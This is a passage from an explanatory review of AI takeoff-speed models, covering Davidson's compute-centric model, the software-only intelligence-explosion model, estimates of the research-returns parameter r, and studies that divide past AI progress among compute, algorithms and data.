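| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only keeps pace | Output with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
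| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Faster software research raises algorithmic efficiency, and faster hardware research produces chips that do more computation per dollar. Automation elsewhere raises world output, and spending on chips rises with it. If economic growth goes from 3% to 7%, growth in spending on the largest training run also rises by four percentage points. Each of these changes increases effective compute, which increases x and starts another round. Davidson also assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can readily automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already have automated 40% of research tasks.

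In the full model, some work depends on equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise world output only about sixfold. In software research, the limiting equipment is the compute used for experiments.

Davidson didn't expect a shortage of AI workers. If training human-level AI took 10^36 FLOP, the world would have enough chips to run about ten trillion copies by the time it was trained. But if 10^28 FLOP were enough, human-level AI would arrive when the world had far fewer chips, and he accepted that there might be too few copies to speed up research much.

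### The 2023 forecast

Using his best guess for every input, Davidson got a takeoff of eight years from a simple calculation that included only human investment. The additional bottlenecks in the full model lengthened this to about twelve years, and automation then shortened it to about five.

To allow for uncertainty, he ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median was shorter than the best-guess result partly because he discarded inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Discarding them reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. Some simulations also made AI research much easier to automate than other work.

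Chips improve almost as fast as software in these simulations. The table gives the median time for each to double at different distances from full automation.

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Software doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

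The last figure for chips is hard to believe. It would mean halving the price of computation about every four months, and new designs have to be manufactured. Davidson's model includes a delay between chip research and production. Forethought points out that software improvements don't face this delay.

The result also depends heavily on how much compute an AI of human ability needs. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to about 2034. A lower requirement takes less growth to reach. It also means that takeoff starts while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips, so developers can still put a larger share of them into one run.

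In his personal estimate, Davidson kept the median at three years but widened the 80% interval to 0.3–20 years. He thought a sudden jump in ability could make takeoff faster than the model allows, and that delays in using AI or gathering data could make it slower.

### Compute since 2023

Investment in AI software and hardware was tens of billions of dollars a year when Davidson wrote. Capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so the wake-up in spending has happened.

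He underestimated how quickly compute would grow afterwards. If chip spending and FLOP per dollar each double every three years, the computing power sold grows about 1.6-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. The comparison is rough, since annual sales and the total stock can grow at different rates for a while, but the difference is large.

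*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts newer data from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, which raises the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. Without counting any speedup from AI itself, this shortens the time needed to cross a 10,000-fold gap from ten years to 3.7 years.

If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year through a 2.9-year takeoff, it would rise between 56-fold and 106-fold, covering roughly half of a 10,000-fold gap when measured in factors of ten. If compute were fixed, better algorithms would have to cover the whole gap.

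Growth at this pace can't last long without a much larger economy. Two more triplings would take capital spending to about $9 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of world output when Davidson wrote. If takeoff begins after investment has levelled off, assuming fixed compute will be a better approximation than it is today.

### Later models with compute in the loop

Davidson assumed that spending would speed up after the wake-up, without working out how much anyone would want to invest, and he called such assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment part of the model. It joins a compute-based account of AI development to models of automation and economic growth. AI can raise output, and investors can put some of that output into more compute, but adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly, limit how fast they can build.

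In the AI Futures Model, which several of the forecasters behind AI 2027 published at the end of 2025, compute instead grows along a path that the modellers choose in advance. The model's forecasts include the benefit of a growing chip supply. AI can speed up coding and get better at choosing which experiments to run, but it doesn't add to that supply.

Feedback through hardware can come from better chips or from more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, about 65% for chip technology and about 80% for chip production. The two hardware loops, which fixed-compute models omit, have the higher estimates but also take longer to complete a cycle.

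### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model how such loops combine. In their network of research sectors, progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. In a second loop, higher economic output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes faster than exponential if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

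A simplified case with two sectors shows what hardware adds. Let A be the efficiency of software and H the performance of chips, and suppose AI does all the research in both sectors. The amount of research is then proportional to A × H. If a doubling of cumulative research doubles A by r_s times and H by r_h times, it doubles their product r_s + r_h times. Research accelerates when

r_s + r_h > 1

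With chips fixed, H can't change and the condition becomes r_s > 1. Suppose r_s is 0.7 and r_h is 0.5. Progress in either sector would slow down if the other stood still, but the two returns add up to 1.2, so progress accelerates when both improve together. Davidson's 2023 estimates, 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware, meet the combined condition by a wide margin, while software alone meets its condition narrowly. The hardware estimate is too high for this purpose, though, because chip research needs laboratories and test equipment that AI can't supply by thinking. Hardware contributes less than its full return when AI does only some of the work.

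Fixing compute also removes most of the economic loop, since extra income can no longer buy chips. Losing this could matter more than losing better designs. If AI and machines did all the work of making chips, doubling cumulative investment would roughly double the number of chips. That would add 1 to the left side of the condition, so any positive return to research would be enough for acceleration. This extreme case requires automated mines, factories and power stations as well as automated engineers, but it helps explain why Forethought gave chip production the best odds.

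In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite output at a finite date. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is better read as a period of rapid acceleration that ends at some physical limit. Because sectors other than software also contribute, the result doesn't show what would happen if chips were held fixed.

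Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks in research, caused by tasks AI still can't do, don't overturn their result if automation of those tasks advances fast enough. Speed matters because the possible gain in research output grows with the share of tasks automated. In the 2023 model's formula, unlimited AI work can multiply output by 1,000 when 90% of research tasks are automated and by a million when 99% are. If automation stopped at 90%, research could still become much faster, but the multiplier would stop growing and increasingly hard problems would gradually offset the gain.

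## The software-only model of Eth and Davidson (2025)

Two years after publishing his compute-centric model, Davidson removed chips, spending and the wider economy from the feedback loop. In a report for Forethought, he and Eth ask whether AI progress could accelerate even if the number and quality of chips stayed fixed. Their report is the fullest modern argument for setting hardware aside, and Davidson extended it in two more papers the same year.

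### Why software might be enough

Eth and Davidson argue that AI can improve without waiting for new chips, because researchers already find ways to get more out of the chips they have. They are replying to sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who often object that however clever an AI becomes, somebody still has to design better processors and build the factories that make them.

A company could put a very large number of automated researchers to work on AI software. Its training chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system in 2025, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to grow to many millions within a few years. By comparison, they guess that a few hundred thousand people worldwide work on AI software, and that most of them don't work on frontier systems.

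The first AI able to do all the research might be very expensive to run. If it needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson answer that the cost would soon fall. This is plausible given their estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months with people doing most of the research. They guess that a full AI workforce would shorten the doubling time to a month or two. After this one-off jump, the pace could rise further, hold steady or slow.

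Eth and Davidson count better data and scaffolding as software, so an acceleration driven mostly by better data would qualify as a software intelligence explosion. Such an acceleration could not occur in a model that held data fixed as well as chips.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates the software loop from two hardware loops, one for improving chips and one for making more of them.

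| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data, fine-tuning and scaffolding | About 3 months to train a leading model, much less for fine-tuning |
| Chip technology | Does the research of firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Weeks to start making a new design, about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist |
| Chip production | Mines materials, builds factories and runs them, using robots | Years to build a factory |

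The 12-month figure assumes that the stock of AI chips doubles as fast as NVIDIA's revenue from them, which was doubling about once a year. New chips also need data centres and electricity before they can be used for research. A company could get enough new chips for its own training runs sooner by taking a larger share of what the factories make.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in the order of the table. AI companies can study their own researchers and generate whatever training data they need to automate their work. Chip research is harder to automate because experts pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices and testing a chip requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots, and progress toward them has been slow.

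Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, software could go through several rounds of improvement before many better chips were ready, which is a good reason to study the software loop first. But adding the hardware loops raises the odds of acceleration. Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war. If software alone isn't enough, the explosion may come later and build up more slowly.

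### Harder ideas and a growing workforce

Another common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson agree, and use a toy example to work out how much this matters. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI's efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

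If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates in this one because the research needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

The research equation introduced earlier gives the same condition:

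dA/dt = d × R^λ × A^(1−β)

On fixed chips, the number of automated researchers is proportional to efficiency, so R = n × A, where n is a constant. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = d × n^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. In other words, the benefit of a larger workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. Dividing one by the other gives

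r = λ/β

and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

This r equals the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If λ is 1, the original equation makes A^β grow in proportion to cumulative research, so doubling that research multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings. For other values of λ, the two definitions agree as long as research input grows at a steady percentage rate.

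Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. When λ = 1, this factor is 2^(1/r − 1). The times below assume that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.3 days | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 11 days | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
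| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 4.8 months | 25 months | No finite total |

The totals in the first two rows are finite because each doubling takes a constant fraction, q, of the time the previous one took. The doubling times add up to 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q) when q is below 1. Taken literally, a finite total means that software efficiency doubles infinitely many times, and so becomes infinite, by a definite date.

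Real chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to cross them, so efficiency has a ceiling and r must eventually fall towards zero. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last while r is above 1, and more time once r drops below 1. A starting value above 1 means that progress will accelerate at first, but the total gain depends on how far away the ceiling is and how r falls as efficiency approaches it.

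Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They estimated that AI capacity was already growing about 64-fold a year, but that figure includes growth in compute.

### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research, by comparing how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast cumulative human research has grown. If efficiency doubles every 10 months and cumulative research doubles every 14 months, r is 1.4. Eth and Davidson take most of their estimates from Epoch AI.

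| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Compute needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | Efficiency of the program | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic problems) | Efficiency of the program | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Efficiency of the program | 1.1 |

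Computer vision is the closest of these to current AI, but the 90% interval for its estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, so a change in their average ability would distort the result. The estimate also concerns the compute needed to train a system, not to run it. However, Eth and Davidson point out that the two fell at almost the same rate in an OpenAI study of image recognition, halving about every 16 months for training and every 15 for running.

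The other fields are less relevant because the programs for chess, logic problems and linear programming didn't use deep learning, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures savings in data. For language models, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high as in computer vision.

Growing compute may also have inflated the deep-learning estimates. Researchers could run more experiments each year and pick the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, which matters if gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues reported. Allowing for this lowered Eth and Davidson's best guess for r from about 1 to 4 down to about 0.5 to 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware at between 30% and 60%.

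Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made the adjustments one at a time.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for the lack of new hardware scales to explore | 1.7 |
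| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

For the fifth row, Davidson and Houlden compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI had found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI had found that it doubled every 16 months, but held performance at a fixed level, which excluded algorithms useful only in larger systems. Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16 to correct for the difference. For the last row, they assumed that r would fall steadily to zero as software improved by ten orders of magnitude, and that researchers would achieve three of those by 2030.

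Eth and Davidson then gave r a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2. This gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The reliability of that figure depends on the series of adjustments behind it, several of which are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

### Counting capability as well as efficiency

The largest upward adjustment is for capability. When a training method becomes more efficient, a company can train the same model with less compute and run more copies, or it can use the same compute to train a better model. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

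An estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates why counting capability raises r. According to Davidson and Houlden's report of it, a million-fold increase in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, each of which thinks four times as fast and is significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed amount to 4,000 times as much thinking, or only about 0.6 doublings for each doubling of effective compute. Counting only those gains would leave out the value of better thinking and so underestimate r.

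The value of better thinking is hard to measure. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments suggesting that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies. Studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They settled on 2. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other adjustments the same, their median r would have been almost exactly 1.

They also estimate r without any gain in capability and get a value between 1 and 2, which they call broadly consistent with their main result. But this estimate leaves out the last three deductions in the table, for experiment compute, hardware scale and worsening returns. Applying the same proportional deductions would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. By their figures, software progress probably accelerates only if more capable models are much better at research. For this reason, Tadepalli (2026) treats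 efficiency and capability as separate conditions.

### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can do all AI research. They define this as the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, with no extra compute for experiments.

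In their formula, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of research by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8, because they duplicate some of one another's work. Together these give a 15-fold speedup rather than a 900-fold one. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers ranged from 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

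Eth and Davidson assume that software and compute each produced half of recent AI progress. If software improved eight times as fast while compute stayed fixed, AI would therefore progress at four times the recent overall rate. If that pace held for a year without speeding up further, it would produce four years of progress at the recent rate.

The initial jump matters more than the later acceleration. At their median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, compared with 11% less in the earlier example with r at 1.2. The difference arises because they allow for duplicated work and for experiments that don't speed up when the workforce grows. They ran many simulations with different inputs and got these probabilities:

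| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think progress averaged over a year could be more than ten times as fast as before, but not thirty times as fast unless AI research changes fundamentally. They put the chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in AI 2027 at about 20%. Their forecasts are far slower than the fastest possibilities Yudkowsky considered in 2013, in which an explosion takes days or even seconds.

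In another version of the simulation, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it can do everything. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to about 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to the more favourable values they used because this version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve.

The assumption that software produced half of past progress affects how many years of overall progress the software gains equal, but not whether the feedback loop accelerates. Six years of software progress counts as three years of overall progress if software's past share was a half, but only two if it was a third.

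### How far software can improve

To estimate the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden first compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, training would have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. They allow for a gap of 100-fold to a million-fold.

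They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Going further in the direction that separates the ablest people from the rest | 3 to 10 times |
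| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress.

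The first three improvements concern data. In orders of magnitude, they account for about half of the list's lower total and more than half of its upper total. A model that held data fixed as well as chips would therefore need a much lower ceiling.

Gains of this size would be unprecedented in AI. Davidson and Houlden note that Epoch AI had found a 100-fold improvement in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 over three years, but no examples of much larger gains over any period. The bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range is a million-fold. The top of the range may still be too low. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of its authors called the estimates of the limits especially speculative, and accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the simulations allowed and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions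 more likely.

How r falls matters as much as the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from r each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the limit. If r started at 1.2, it would fall to 1, and progress would begin to slow, after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range, this would happen after efficiency had improved by a little less than a hundredfold. If r started at 2, progress would accelerate for half of the doublings.

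This rule is a guess, and they say it could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if later improvements needed enormous experiments, or hold up until software was nearly at its limit. Early automation makes acceleration more likely, because r will have had less time to fall. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

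### The time needed to retrain

Most of the delay in the software loop comes from training new models. At three months a run, AI could go through only four generations a year, however fast its research became.

One answer is to improve AI through better scaffolding, better prompts and short rounds of fine-tuning, which can all be ready much sooner than a model retrained from scratch. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that these methods might not be enough to keep progress going.

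The other answer is to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a company can use a factor of three to finish sooner and a factor of ten to train a better model. Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The total never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. Eth and Davidson cite a simple model by Davidson in which retraining lengthens the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI by a factor of one to three.

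Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining in their simulations by requiring the length of a training run to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. In a typical explosion, software has to double about five times before the pace doubles, or six times with retraining, because the company uses one doubling to shorten training. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 57% with retraining and 56% without. Retraining slows acceleration, but it also slows the later deceleration, because training runs can become longer again as progress slows.

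The test assumes that a company can always use efficiency gains to shorten training. Eth and Davidson are less sure. They accept that a company might be unable to keep shortening its training runs while keeping r above 1, because an efficiency gain used to save time can't also make the next model more capable.

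## Dividing past progress among compute, algorithms and data

Eth and Davidson assume that software and compute each produced half of recent AI progress. Researchers estimate algorithms' share by subtracting the effect of compute from total progress, so any error in measuring that effect changes the estimate for algorithms.

### The residual method

Economists call what is left after such a subtraction the residual. In productivity estimates, it also includes whatever they failed to measure, such as better-trained workers.

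For AI, the subtraction requires a measure of capability and an estimate of how much capability extra compute buys. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assume that

capability = s × ln(T) + b

where T is training compute, s is the effect of compute, and b covers everything else. To estimate s, they compare smaller and larger models that one company trained with the same algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/s).

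The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite, ln(T) rose by about 1.5 a year. Compute then accounts for 1.5 × s points of the yearly improvement, and algorithms account for the rest.

| Assumed effect of compute, s | Rise explained by compute | Rise left over | Share credited to algorithms | Implied yearly gain in efficiency |
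|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 45% | 3.5-fold |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 54% | 5.9-fold |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 67% | 22-fold |

The rows use the same models and scores and differ only in the assumption about compute. The estimate of algorithmic progress still rises sixfold from top to bottom because s enters the calculation twice. If compute has a weaker effect, it explains less of the improvement, and matching each point of the remainder would take more compute.

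All three values of s are realistic. The first comes from Meta's Llama 2 models, the last comes from its Llama 3.1 models, and 0.168 is the average over three Llama families of four models each. Ho and colleagues don't know why the effect looks so much weaker in Llama 3.1, and they trust that estimate less than the others.

### Estimates from 2022 to 2026

Erdil and Besiroglu made an early estimate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They found that better algorithms and more compute had contributed roughly equally to progress in image classification. They divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that introduces the contributing factors in every possible order and averages the gain from each.

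For language models, the usual reference was *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Researchers at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a little under a 3-fold improvement per year. They assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers, later called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He also reported an objection from Parker Whitfill of MIT that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

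The 2025 benchmark study's central estimate is about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues calculate that with training compute fixed, better algorithms could raise capability by about 0.3 points a year, a little over half the actual rate. This calculation assumes that researchers would have found the same improvements without ever-larger computers to work on.

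Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months. They measured how it rises with compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and subtracted the effect of compute from the overall trend. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold.

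If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year over the same period, algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in time horizon, or 31% and 71% at the two ends of the interval.

The 46% of growth attributed to algorithms may itself depend on growing compute. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, including the part due to algorithms. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually slow. Whitfill and colleagues made compute the only input partly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks research depends mainly on researchers could accept the same 46% and expect algorithms to keep improving even if compute stopped growing.

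Ho's own guess in early 2026 was about 10-fold a year, counting improvements made after the main training run, though he said his guess might change from day to day.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its method requires no assumption about the effect of compute. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the study tracks over time the smallest amount of training compute with which a model had reached that score. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

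| Source | Measure of capability | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, using later data) |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95% interval) |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Overall judgment | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |
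| MIRI | Ten benchmarks, catch-up only | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval around a judgment of 20) |

Every range includes both 3-fold and 10-fold, so the studies are compatible with one another but leave the rate uncertain. The statistical estimates also assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

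### Catching up and advancing the frontier

MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone has first reached it. A takeoff model instead needs the rate at which algorithms alone improve the best model at the frontier.

Catching up can be much faster because a better model already exists. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or use the large model to write training data. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Rivals also learn from the first success that the goal is achievable, and sometimes how to achieve it.

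Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^26 FLOP, then uses that model's outputs to train a second model that is nearly as capable with 10^25. The compute needed for that level of ability has fallen tenfold. But the company may be no better at training a stronger model with 10^26 FLOP, since it has nothing stronger to copy. The smaller model could still speed up a takeoff if it takes less compute to run.

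Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the 2025 benchmark study, criticised the estimate in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He first argued that it depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Shah withdrew the claim after the researcher left out both models and found that the weighted average fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

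He still thought the method overestimates progress. Developers are more likely to have trained newer models with the benchmarks in mind, and reasoning models do extra computation while answering, which training compute doesn't include. But he agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up. He forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient 2025 model, would fall about 13-fold over the next year, while MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall.

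### How much of the residual is data

All these residuals can include better data as well as better algorithms. If better data produced most of the residual, a model that holds data fixed would greatly overestimate algorithmic progress by using the past rate.

Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress came from better data. He compares Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. Their architectures and training methods are nearly identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mainly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's developers added vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the abilities that benchmarks test. Llama 2 probably still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't cover. Part of the measured progress may therefore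 be a change in what models are good at.

Millidge wrote from experience in the field and offered no measurements. He suggested getting them by training old and new designs on old and new datasets, using the same amount of compute each time.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, reports an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public dataset and one public training recipe, meaning the architecture and training settings. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Counted in doublings, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

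When the researchers compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 pair, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two figures together, as C = A × T would suggest. The separate gains must overlap, or depend on which dataset each recipe is paired with.

The researchers recognise that the experiment is also biased towards data in two ways. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit more than large ones from careful filtering of their training data. And much of the work on recipes was meant to make larger training runs possible, by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory, and an experiment on small models doesn't measure that benefit.

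Whether data could drive a takeoff on fixed chips depends on where the data comes from. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so much. Companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge doubts that covering human skills one by one this way would suddenly lead to superintelligence, but Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could test many changes to a dataset by training models on each version and comparing the results. Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion might come from AI building better training tasks, a form of progress that may depend less on larger training runs.

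### Byrnes's finer breakdown

Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like algorithm to replace language models, divided progress since 2018 into smaller parts. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he attributes most of the improvement in learning algorithms to the transformer and to a 2022 correction in the balance between model size and data. He thinks everything else in this category adds up to less than a 10-fold improvement, or about 30% a year. He couldn't quantify the contribution of the methods that let models handle long texts.

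Byrnes treats optimisations for particular hardware separately. These include programs that use a chip's memory better and arithmetic with less precise numbers. Such gains have a ceiling, as those from kernels do. For example, no number can take up less than one bit. Byrnes thinks optimisation might make a hasty first version run 20 times faster on a fixed set of chips, but it couldn't then deliver another 20-fold gain every few years.

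An earlier version of the essay put the gain from these optimisations at up to 20-fold, but a commenter said it was lower in practice. The commenter listed published figures for utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves: 30% for a 2019 system on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and between 38% and 55% for two large systems in 2024. That is less than a twofold improvement. Byrnes rewrote the passage in response. Large clusters lose more time to communication between chips, so engineers have to keep optimising just to hold utilisation steady.

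This makes it easy to count the same gain twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of peak speed, then buys more, and communication delays reduce the figure to 40%. Its engineers bring it back to 60% and report a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. An outsider who assumes 60% utilisation throughout has already included that gain in the growth of compute. Byrnes suspects that double counting explains part of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that such improvements were worth about 4-fold a year. But Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

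To check his breakdown, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019. He suggests that cheaper hardware reduced the cost 6-fold, learning algorithms 5-fold, optimisations 2.5-fold and data 8-fold. He picked these numbers to fit the total, so they show that his account is possible but are little evidence for it.

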